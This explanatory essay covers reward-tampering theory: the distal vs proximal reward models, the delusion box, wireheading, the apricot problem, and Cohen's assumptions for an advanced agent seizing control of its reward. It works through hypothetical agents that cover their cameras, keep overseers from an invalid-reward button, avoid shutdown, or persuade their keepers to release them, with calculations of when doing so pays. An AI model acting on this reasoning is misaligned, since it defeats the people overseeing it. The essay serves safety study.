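The agent adds up its rewards over its horizon, which assumes that goodness is a property of individual moments and that a good year can make up for a bad one. Suppose one universe scores 0.9 for 10 years and 0 for the next 90, while another scores 0.5 for all 100 years. With one reading a year, the totals are 9 and 50, so an agent with a 100-year horizon chooses the second universe. An agent with a 10-year horizon compares 9 with 5 and chooses the first. Both agents use the same box, and its readings don't determine which agent is right.

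Someone who cares about the heights a civilisation reaches might still prefer the short golden age. Others care whether things improve or decline. Ninety years at 0 followed by ten at 0.9 also adds up to 9, but many people would rather see a world recover than collapse. It also matters whether 0 means a lifeless universe or the worst possible one. Cohen's phrase "a fraction of how good it could be" defines 1 but doesn't settle this, so the ninety years after the golden age could be empty of life or full of horror.

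Some goods depend on the past. Imagine two universes that are identical today down to the last atom. In one, a village has grain because somebody kept a promise to deliver it. In the other, nobody made a promise, and the villagers falsely remember one. If keeping promises matters in itself, the universes differ in value, but a G that depends only on the present gives them the same number.

The obvious remedy is to treat the history of the universe as part of its state, so that G can depend on who promised what. The designers must then choose carefully when a kept promise counts. If keeping a promise raises every later reading, a promise kept in the first year adds far more to the total than one kept in the last. Including the future in G causes the same problem. A good third year would raise the readings for years one, two and three, so it would count three times in the agent's total.

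### When a reward can express a goal

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward number. If that were true without qualification, it would answer the worries about comparability and time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals can't be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what came before. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can't use a Markov reward to convey the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid when all four directions are equally acceptable.

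A smaller example shows why. Bob walks through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Alice wants him to turn a different way in the second room and doesn't care which turn comes first. Write x_L and x_R for the rewards in the first room, and y_L and y_R for those in the second. Then

(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L) = (x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R)

The left side adds the totals for the two acceptable routes, and the right side adds the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

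Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each setting they tested in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks were impossible to express. They also found efficient algorithms that build a suitable reward or show that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for the box because G must be the same function in whatever world the agent brings about.

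Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, and a version of their theorem exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Preferences between possible histories must meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth about time. Put the same step in front of two possible futures. The step may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor from 0 to 1, but the factor must be the same for every pair of futures. In symbols, if u is the value of a history, r(t) the reward for a step t and γ(t) the factor, then a history h with t in front of it has the value

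u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The agent in front of the box adds its rewards without shrinking any of them, so its factor is always 1.

Promises break the fifth condition. Suppose giving some grain to village B is better by 0.1 than giving it to village A, because B needs it more. Once someone has promised it to A, giving it to A is better by 0.2. The step "promise the grain to A" has changed the difference from −0.1 to +0.2, which would take a factor of −2. Bowling and colleagues point out that the change in value from each new step still gives a reward in such cases, but calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. Including the history in the state supplies that memory. It also solves Alice's problem, since Bob can then earn a reward for turning the other way.

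Memory doesn't help with goals that violate the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can violate them when it includes a limit. For example, a taxi firm might want the most valuable trips it can get while keeping the risk of a crash at or below 2 per cent. The slow route is worth 1 and has a risk of 1 per cent. The fast route is worth 3 and has a risk of 3 per cent, so the firm chooses the slow one. If the taxi goes out only when a coin lands heads, the risks fall to 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Both routes are now within the limit, so the firm switches to the fast one, which violates independence. Anyone who believes we should pursue the good of the world only within limits of this kind, for example to protect people's rights, can't express that belief through G.

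### Why the scale runs from 0 to 1

Adding a constant to every number didn't affect the gamble above, but it can matter when rewards add up over time. Under Bowling and colleagues' theorem, designers may multiply all the rewards by a positive constant but may not add a constant to them. The agent would receive the added constant at every step, so a longer history would include more of it.

Where the scale puts zero matters if the agent can end its own existence. Suppose its horizon is ten steps, the box will stay at 0.5, and an agent that no longer exists receives nothing. Carrying on is worth 5 and ending is worth 0, so the agent carries on. If 1 is subtracted from every reading, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, the universes keep their order and the distances between them. But carrying on is now worth −5 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends itself. If it had no way to do so,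 every course of action would lose the same 10 points and the change of scale would not affect its choice.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for idealised agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general reinforcement learner. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and so receives no observation. They show that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action is expected to bring more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to death whenever one is available.

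An agent that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the danger of its current path falls towards zero, however dangerous that path is. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. It could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a chance of death. Their doubt concerns AIXI's probabilities, which the ten-step example doesn't use. The example requires only an agent that expects no reward after its end.

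Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a risk. The box's scale of 0 to 1 instead gives the agent a reason to keep existing. Even a universe that stays at 0.01 gives the agent 0.1 over ten steps, which is more than it would get by destroying itself.

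An agent that receives reward only while it exists can be set against the good of the universe, even if the box is accurate and the camera works. Suppose the universe scores 0.3 while the agent exists and would score 0.9 without it. The box would then show 0.9, but the agent would not be there to receive that reward, so it prefers ten steps at 0.3. The designers could correct this by adding an explicit value for the agent's absence to its world-model, such as the reading it expects the box to show once it is gone. The agent would have to predict that value, since no camera reading would ever arrive to confirm it.

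## The number on the box and the number the camera sees

When water reached the dry fields, the box showed 0.60, the camera read 0.60 and the agent received a reward of 0.60. To plan its next actions, the agent has to work out what its future rewards will depend on, and the record supports two answers. On the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. (Distal means far from the agent and proximal means near it.)

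Distal model: r_t = b_t

Proximal model: r_t = c_t

As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, c_t = b_t and the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ if something comes between the box and the camera. Under the distal model, holding a sheet of paper marked 1.00 in front of the camera would leave the reward at 0.60, and the agent could get 1.00 only by making the universe as good as it could be. Under the proximal model, the paper would raise the reward to 1.00. Cohen says in Hear This Idea that earlier arguments about the risks of AI missed that both models are viable.

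### Why more data does not help

Bayes' rule specifies how confidence in rival hypotheses should change as evidence arrives. We multiply each hypothesis's probability before the evidence (its *prior*) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts with three models, and the third always predicts a reward of 0.50. The rewards so far are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.60.

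| Model | Prior | Probability it gave to the record | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Proximal | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence eliminates the third model, and both of the others gain from its failure. But the odds between the distal and the proximal model were 3 to 1 before the evidence and are 3 to 1 after it. In general,

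P(distal | record) / P(proximal | record) = [P(record | distal) / P(record | proximal)] × [P(distal) / P(proximal)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The two models give the same probability to every record in which nothing has blocked the camera, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A million more steps would multiply the odds by 1 a million times.

The table treats the models as certain about each reward, but uncertainty doesn't change the result. Before digging the canals, the agent gave them a 90 per cent chance of working. Both models therefore gave a reward of 0.60 a probability of 0.9, and the ratio 0.9 / 0.9 is still 1.

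Which model the agent favours then depends on the prior. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a world-model a prior of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the program that expresses it. This common rule favours short explanations, since each extra bit halves the prior. If the proximal model takes 10 more bits than the distal one, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the distal model and stay there. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model, so it would plan as if the proximal model did not exist. An agent that keeps both would still give the proximal model a probability of about one in a thousand.

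### The sheet of paper

Cohen and Hutter describe in The Conversation how an agent could find out which model is right. It puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, and checks what reward it gets. (Whether an agent would bother to do this depends on further assumptions about the agent.)

Suppose the box shows 0.60 and the paper says 0.85.

| Situation | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
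|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the box | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Paper marked 0.85 in the way | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The distal model gave this result a probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's prior by that 0, so its posterior probability is 0, even if the odds in its favour had been 1,024 to 1.

In practice the agent can't see the box behind the paper, so it needs some reason to think the display still shows 0.60. It might use a second camera, or rely on its knowledge that holding up a piece of paper does not improve the world. Suppose it allows one chance in 1,000 that the true value happened to jump to 0.85 at that moment. Odds of 3 to 1 for the distal model then become about 333 to 1 against it. A second sheet, marked 0.35, would make the odds about 333,000 to 1 against.

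No experiment can likewise refute the idea that the reward is the number that arrives, because the agent would have to receive a reward that had not arrived. Suppose the designers notice the paper and type in 0.60 by hand. The agent now receives 0.60 while the camera sees 0.85, which refutes the camera version of the proximal model. But the agent can conclude that its reward is whatever number enters the computer, whether from a camera or a keyboard.

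Cohen and colleagues describe this in terms of what the designers wanted. The agent may suppose that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself", and no observation can show otherwise. In another version of their abstract, they write that the agent can never tell "the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is the state of the world it reports. The paper test doesn't contradict this, because it can only provide evidence against the referent being the goal.

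Adding an exception to the distal model would not help the designers. Under the revised model, the reward equals the number on the box unless something blocks the view, in which case it equals what the camera sees. This fits every result, including the one with the paper, but it also predicts a reward of 1.00 for a sheet marked 1.00, as the proximal model does. Since the agent chooses actions by the reward it predicts, it would act the same way on either model, even if it still regarded the box as the proper source of its reward and the paper as a malfunction.

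When one of the podcast's hosts asks where the reward is actually coming from, Cohen describes the sheet of paper, but adds that if the agent never interrupts the channel, the two models are "both equally correct". This is true of their predictions but misleading about what determines the reward. Suppose one theory says a worker's pay depends on the hours worked, and another says it depends on the hours written on the timesheet. If every timesheet is honest, both theories predict every payslip. Even so, a false timesheet would change the pay without any change in the hours worked. Similarly, there is a fact about what a sheet of paper would do in front of the camera, even if nobody ever holds one up. Cohen's remark is best read as a point about evidence. An agent that believes the distal model has not overlooked anything in its record, because both models predict the same record when the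 channel is never interrupted.

### Models nearer to the agent

The camera is only one point on the channel from the box to the agent. Cohen points out that there is a proximal model for each point on that channel.

| The reward equals the number… | An experiment that would refute this |
|---|---|
| on the box | Hold up a sheet of paper |
| the camera sees | Send a different number down the wire |
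| on the wire | Overwrite the memory cell |
| in the memory cell | None, if the agent reads its reward from this cell |

The sheet of paper also changes the number at every later point, so the test result fits the camera, wire and memory-cell models equally well. Their relative odds stay at their prior values, as those of the distal and proximal models did before.

Which of these models the agent believes affects what it would tamper with. If it is convinced that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it has no reason to rewrite the memory cell, because it doesn't expect any reward from doing so. Cohen makes this point when a host suggests that the agent might alter its own code. The host also asks whether the agent could erase its memory of low rewards, and Cohen replies that he knows of no model consistent with the past data in which this would increase reward.

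The list could also begin with a model in which the reward equals the goodness of the universe itself. No experiment could distinguish that model from the one in which the reward equals the number on the box, because the box displays the true value in every state the agent can reach. With an ordinary instrument, the agent could tell even these two models apart by making the reading differ from the true value, for example by holding a lighter under a thermometer.

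The same ambiguity arises when the agent receives no reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that goal. In Cohen's distal model, people acted to do good and avoid terrible harm. But every human action in the agent's data also reliably caused a record of a human-like action to enter the machine. In the proximal model, people acted to produce these records, so the agent would take over the machine to make sure such records kept entering it. Cohen allows that an agent might find the proximal model less plausible from the start here than in the case of the box.

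### A button for invalid rewards

As a fix, one of the podcast's hosts suggests that the designers hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines them doing this with a button that signals to the computer that the current reward is not the real one.

Suppose the box shows 0.60, the designers hold up a sheet marked 0.85, and they press the button. What the agent can learn depends on what the button does. If pressing it means that the agent gets no reward at that step, there is no number to predict, and the proximal model can say anything it likes about such steps. If pressing it means that the right reward is anything but 0.85, the original proximal model is wrong. But a slightly longer one fits:

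r_t = c_t if nobody presses the button, and r_t = 0 if somebody does

The amended proximal model predicts zero and the distal model predicts 0.60, so both agree with the designers' signal that the reward would not be 0.85. If the agent later holds up a sheet when nobody is at the button, it will receive the number on the sheet, as the amended proximal model predicts and the distal model does not. An agent that plans with the amended model has reason both to cover the box and to keep people away from the button.

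The button helps somewhat, because it makes the amended proximal model longer. If the extra clause takes 10 bits, Hibbard's rule turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the distal model into 3,072 to 1. Cohen suggests that designers might use moves like this to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to find out whether that is reasonable. But extra demonstrations add little, because the designers could press the button for sheets of paper, replica boxes and doctored software, and the single clause "unless somebody presses the button" would cover them all.

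### What makes a signal about the box

Cohen takes his terms from the *problem of distal content* in the philosophy of mind. When you see a chair across the room, light travels from the chair to your eyes, forms a pattern on your retinas and sets off signals in your nerves. The problem is to explain why your perception is about the chair and not the light or the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that you must represent the chair as a solid object at a distance, or you would not try to walk over and sit on it. A perception can't simply be about whatever causes it, because the chair, the light and the pattern all cause it. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* similarly asks why a thought about a cow isn't about a cow-shaped impression on the retina.

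The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria harmed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-poor sediment on the ocean floor. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets may have misrepresented where the oxygen was, or they may have correctly represented the local magnetic field, which in this case was no help in avoiding oxygen. Dretske concluded that nothing in so simple an organism determines which description is correct.

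On Karen Neander's solution, the perception is about the cow rather than the impression on the retina because the impression carries information about the cow, but the cow carries none about the impression. By this standard the reward is about the box, because the camera reading carries information about the display and not the other way round. But an agent could accept this and still expect 0.85 from the sheet of paper, because Neander's account explains what a signal means, not what number the agent will get.

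Dretske's own solution was to look at animals with several ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state. That state is about the snake, which the image and the sound have in common, and not about either one alone, since the other also produces it. One could still say that the state is about "the image or the sound", but Dretske replied that an animal able to learn new signs, such as a smell, has no fixed list of them. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies. Garson nevertheless prefers Dretske's solution to its recent rivals.

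Designers could imitate it by pointing three cameras at the box, so that a single sheet of paper would fool only one of them. But the agent needs one reward, so some software has to combine the three readings, perhaps by taking the middle one. A proximal model can then equate the reward with the combined number. The extra cameras make that model longer and the experiment harder, much as the button did, but they don't make the model false.

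Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* describes the case closest to the agent's. It imagines a species whose visual system could recognise a surface under many kinds of light, but whose ancestors only ever lived in one kind. The surface and the light reaching the eye always went together for those ancestors, so their history gives no reason to say that the perception is about one rather than the other. Balthazar offers this as a minor objection to a theory by Peter Schulte, but it also describes the agent's situation well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Unlike the species, which depended on a change in the light to separate the two, the agent can use a sheet of paper to make the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box.

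### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about reward in a different way in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box, of which the sheet of paper is a crude version, sits between the environment and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent gives it. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace each reward with 1.

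The agent may not be sure that it has one. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the delusion box is worth at least P × 1, even if the agent gets nothing when the device turns out not to exist. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without the device would pay the maximum reward. Using it is therefore certain to be better once

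P > P r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects 0.60 from honest work, it will use the delusion box once P exceeds 0.71. If it expects 0.99, P must exceed about 0.990. These thresholds are cautious because they assume the worst about trying the box and the best about not trying it. If the agent would still get 0.60 after a failed attempt, any probability above zero would be enough. Hibbard says that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and adds that an agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

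Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent. The reward-maximiser uses the delusion box. So does an agent whose goal is a pattern of observations, since it can feed itself that pattern. An agent that tries to predict its inputs also uses the box, to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use it consistently, since it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. The reward-maximiser can replace its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it stays fully informed about the world while the other two users blind themselves. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, a reward-maximiser may behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

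In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard says that, for reward-maximisers, the delusion box is precisely analogous to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

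In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward is part of the agent's input by definition. The agent may doubt whether it can change that input, but it is certain that the input is what counts. In the magic box example, the agent must first learn what its reward depends on. It could reasonably believe that the reward depends on the box until the sheet of paper changes its mind.

### An apricot on a plate

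The ambiguity also appears in a much humbler task. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. A camera shows the agent the room, and a human observer presses a button to reward it whenever there is an apricot on the plate. This can fail in four ways:

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- It gains control of the button.
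- It changes how a press of the button turns into an input.
- It takes over the input itself.

Arbital turns the example into a toy problem. The variable E_1 is 1 when an apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise. Other variables describe the rest of the environment, including anything that could produce a reward without an apricot. In training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example to numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the agent can't affect the variables that would allow cheating, and the reward R always equals E_1. Then the designers lift the restriction. Some of the newly allowed actions produce a reward without an apricot, and they are easier than fetching one.

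An agent trained with standard methods would probably supply apricots at first and switch to the easier actions later. A solution would be an agent that uses its new freedom to get apricots onto the plate more effectively. Switching off the agent's learning after training doesn't count as a solution. The agent must also be able to interfere with its camera, such as by putting a television screen in front of it. Otherwise, an apparent success might only show that the agent had learned to pursue a certain image, which the designers had made impossible to fake.

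The toy problem has its own version of the invalid-reward button, an extra signal Q that the agent receives when it has obtained R by cheating. A capable enough agent will be able to interfere with Q too. Arbital therefore suggests repeatedly giving the agent new ways to cheat while Q is switched on, then switching Q off and seeing whether the agent has learned in general not to cheat. In a comment on the page, Yudkowsky worries that the agent may learn to avoid only the interference it causes itself. If a stranger started tampering with the reward button, he would put more hope in an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its reward.

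Replacing the human observer with a magic box would prevent the first two of Arbital's four failures but not the last two, which are failures of delivery. The ambiguity remains even with the magic box, which is the best possible observer, so a better observer in the apricot story, such as one who tastes the fruit, would not remove it. The Bayesian calculation shows why, since it used only the fact that the camera reading matched the display, and the odds would have been the same if the display had been wrong every time.

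For this reason, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which researchers use when an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The term suggests that the designers could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. With the magic box, they have specified it perfectly, but the agent can still learn that putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera earns more reward than building a canal.

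## The six assumptions behind the prediction that the agent interferes

Cohen and colleagues use six assumptions to predict whether an agent would test its reward with a sheet of paper, and what it would do with the result. If the first four are true, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably run the test. If the last two are also true, it will probably go on to take control of what its camera sees, and people will be unable to stop it. Cohen later explained that "sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the world if it tried, so the argument doesn't apply to an AI that is only as clever as a person.

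### Assumption 1: the agent thinks of both models

One assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including how it produces reward. People have thought of both the distal and the proximal model, so the agent will too.

Cohen defends this by pointing to tasks that nobody could do well otherwise. An agent treating a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it were at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses, then apply what it learned in the remaining rounds.

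A program can be good at a task without any hypotheses about reward, however. A chess program only needs to play good moves. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but replies that some of the most valuable work resembles the series of video games, because the agent has to find out along the way what counts as success. He also regrets that the wording of the assumption doesn't make it plain that the agent will think about where its reward comes from. (Other critics doubt that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward at all.)

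*General agents need world models* (2025) gives the assumption some mathematical support. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. But the proof covers environments that the agent can observe completely, and the agent in front of the box sees only the number that arrives, not how it got there. The theorem is a good reason to expect a competent agent to make accurate predictions, but a weaker reason to expect it to consider two explanations of the same rewards.

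### Assumption 2: the agent weighs what it could learn

An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen argues that it is hard to be extremely competent in the world while choosing badly what to find out. Such an agent would still leave some questions uninvestigated. For example, Cohen says it shouldn't bother to test two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards.

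A test can be worthwhile even when the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives that model a probability of 0.001 and has a horizon of 1,000,000 steps. Ordinary behaviour earns 0.7 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true, and the agent gives up 10 units of reward to run the test. If the model is true, finding this out lets the agent gain an extra 0.3 per step, or 300,000 in all. At a probability of 0.001, the expected gain is 300, well above the 10 units given up.

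In general, let p be the probability of the proximal model, g the gain per step from controlling the camera, H the horizon and C the cost of the test. The agent should run the test if

p × g × H > C

| Probability of the proximal model | Horizon in steps | Expected gain | Cost | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 | No |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | No |
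| One in a billion | 1,000 | 0.0000003 | 10 | No |

At a probability of 0.001, the test is worth running once the horizon exceeds about 33,000 steps, which is a little over nine hours at one step per second. At a probability of one in a billion, the horizon must exceed about 33 billion steps, or more than 1,000 years.

The calculation leaves out the risk that an attempt to gain control fails. Suppose the test has shown that the proximal model is true, and the agent is considering whether to seize the camera. If it fails, people switch it off and it earns nothing more. With a 90 per cent chance of success, trying is worth 900,000 and carrying on as before is worth 700,000. The difference is 200,000, so the test was worth 0.001 × 200,000 = 200 in advance, not 300. With a chance of success below 70 per cent, the agent would carry on as before whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth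 nothing to it.

The calculation also assumes that ordinary behaviour will always earn 0.7. If honest work had already made the world so good that the box showed 0.99, the expected gain from the test would be only 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10, no more than the reward the agent would lose by running it. The test might also alert people, which would lower the chance of seizing the camera later.

The best objection to the second assumption comes from Cohen himself, who has designed an agent that violates it. One of the podcast's hosts asks whether the assumption is necessary, since a competent agent seems likely to weigh information rationally anyway. Cohen replies that it would be a bit bold to leave the assumption out when a counterexample exists. But he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that weigh information rationally, unless somebody makes a special effort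 to build one that doesn't.

### Pessimistic agents and quantilisers

Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe the counterexample in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then scores each course of action by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts for it, and picks the course with the highest score.

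Suppose the agent is considering whether to cover the box with a sheet marked 1.00, and holds three models:

| World-model | Probability | Reward if it leaves the box alone | Reward if it covers the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The sheet raises the reward | 0.08 | 0.7 | 1 |
| People see the sheet and switch the agent off | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

An ordinary agent averages over the models. Covering the box is worth 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.71, so it covers the box. An agent that is 95 per cent pessimistic considers only the first two models, since they account for 98 per cent of its belief. Its worst case is 0.7 whether or not it covers the box, so it has no reason to prefer either option. At 99 per cent it must also include the third model. The worst case for covering the box is then 0, and the agent leaves the box alone. Pessimism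 therefore protects the camera only if it is strong enough to make the agent consider the models that predict a bad outcome from covering the box.

An agent that expects the worst from anything new will hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent can ask the mentor to choose an action, and is more likely to ask if the mentor seems able to get much more reward than the agent expects in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent so pessimistic that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if they can't define that event precisely.

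Something blocking the camera could be such an event, but so could the digging of the first irrigation canal, which a very pessimistic agent might leave to its mentor. Cohen still expects such an agent to outperform humans, because it can generalise a long way from watching what they do. A harder problem is that nobody could compute the agent's beliefs, which range over an enormous class of models. Cohen is hopeful about a similar but practical algorithm, RAMBO-RL, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It trains one neural network to choose actions that earn reward and another to model the environment as unfavourably as the past data allow.

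Quantilisation, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, also breaks the second assumption. It starts from an *imitation learner*, a program that predicts what a person would do and does the same. Cohen considers a good imitation learner safe because no human has ever taken over the world, so a program that did would be a poor imitation. But an imitation learner would be no more capable than the people it copies. A quantiliser instead imitates how a person acts when they do unusually well, for example better than on 90 per cent of occasions.

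This condition limits how far the quantiliser can depart from human behaviour. Keeping only the best tenth of what a person might do makes any single action at most ten times as likely. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of covering the camera, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 100,000. Designers who want better performance could keep only the best trillionth. Cohen thinks that, if the imitation is exact, the result would be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world.

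The imitation won't be exact, though. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitation learner is uncertain what a person would do. It may give a one-in-a-million chance to each of many strange schemes because it can't rule them out. A quantiliser that keeps the best trillionth can then pick whichever of these schemes earns the most reward, which amounts to maximising reward. Cohen has worked on an imitation learner that avoids this by giving probability only to actions it is confident a human would take. With the remaining probability, it asks for another demonstration.

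Chatbot developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for straying too far from its imitation of human text. Cohen expects them to relax the penalty as reinforcement learning improves, since they set its strength based on how well the model performs.

### Assumption 3: no strong bias against the proximal model

Cohen and colleagues also assume that an advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal model. Their argument holds as long as p, the probability in the calculation above, is not tiny, so it doesn't require a bias in the model's favour.

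The probability needed to justify the test depends on the horizon. Under Hibbard's rule, each extra bit halves a model's prior, so one in a billion corresponds to a proximal model about 30 bits longer than the distal one. With a horizon of a million steps and the other figures as before, the test stops being worthwhile when the difference reaches about 15 bits. Each doubling of the horizon raises this limit by one bit.

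Cohen grants an exception for chess. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The proximal model would have to include Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. That model takes so much longer to describe that the agent would never spend time on it.

An agent that does useful work in the real world, however, already needs to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, so it needs only a few extra words to state the proximal model. Cohen also expects developers to give many agents ready-made world-models, just as they now build on pre-trained systems. He compares ruling out a reasonable hypothesis without evidence to human dogmatism, which tends to make people less competent in general.

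The chess exception may be broader than it seems. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, solved valuable problems inside small artificial worlds. Developers could keep setting such problems without ever giving an agent a reason to think about cameras. Cohen replies that somebody had to notice that these small problems were useful. An AI advanced enough to be dangerous could find such problems better than people could, so its operators would have little incentive to find them themselves.

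This reply is about incentives, and operators who are worried about safety would have different ones. The comparison with dogmatism is also weaker when designers aim the bias only at the proximal model, as with the button for invalid rewards, because an agent could be closed-minded about that model but open-minded about everything else.

### Assumption 4: the test is cheap

The agent must expect to lose little by testing which of the two models is true, whichever one turns out to be right, since it doesn't yet know. The test with the sheet of paper meets this condition. If the distal model is true, the reward continues as before and the agent loses only a little time.

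Cohen argues that an agent need only give up as much to run a test as the least demanding version requires. Anyone who denies the assumption must claim that even a brilliant agent couldn't find a way to run the test without giving up much. That claim is plausible for a chess agent, which has perhaps twenty moves to choose from and could send a message to the people watching only through those moves. When an agent has more options, its operators would need to foresee and block every test that requires little sacrifice, and Cohen doubts that they are powerful or brilliant enough to do so.

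They could instead make the experiment impossible by no longer showing the agent its rewards. The agent would still try to maximise the reward it would have received, but it could learn nothing from holding up a sheet of paper. It would never find out what its reward depended on, so it would maximise a weighted average of the two models. It would hold up a sheet marked 1.00 and devote vast resources both to guarding it and to improving the world so that the box showed a high number. Cohen admits that the paper should have listed the possibility of a test as a separate assumption, though he says the assumption about cost technically covers it, because an impossible test has infinite cost.

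*Myopia*, which means giving the agent a short horizon, limits what the agent could gain from the test. An agent that cares about five steps could gain at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from controlling the camera, even if it were certain of the proximal model, and it would lose 10 by running the test. But a myopic agent also gives up long-term projects. With a horizon of one step, the agent in the farming region handed out grain and never dug the canals.

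It is hard to say how short the horizon must be. Cohen can't easily imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour. But if a clock signals the end of the hour, the agent could earn more by breaking the clock so that the signal never comes and the rewards continue. Designers should therefore judge the horizon by the time needed to break the clock rather than to take over the world.

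### Assumption 5: lasting control is possible

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve something if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. The relevant achievement here is taking control of the reward and keeping it.

An agent that can only produce text can still have a rich range of actions, because people may act on what they read. Cohen cites a role-playing exercise in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade the people in charge of it to give it wider access to the world. All three had believed that nothing could persuade them, but two gave in. The exercise is weak evidence because it involved only three people with nothing real at stake, though an AI might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was.

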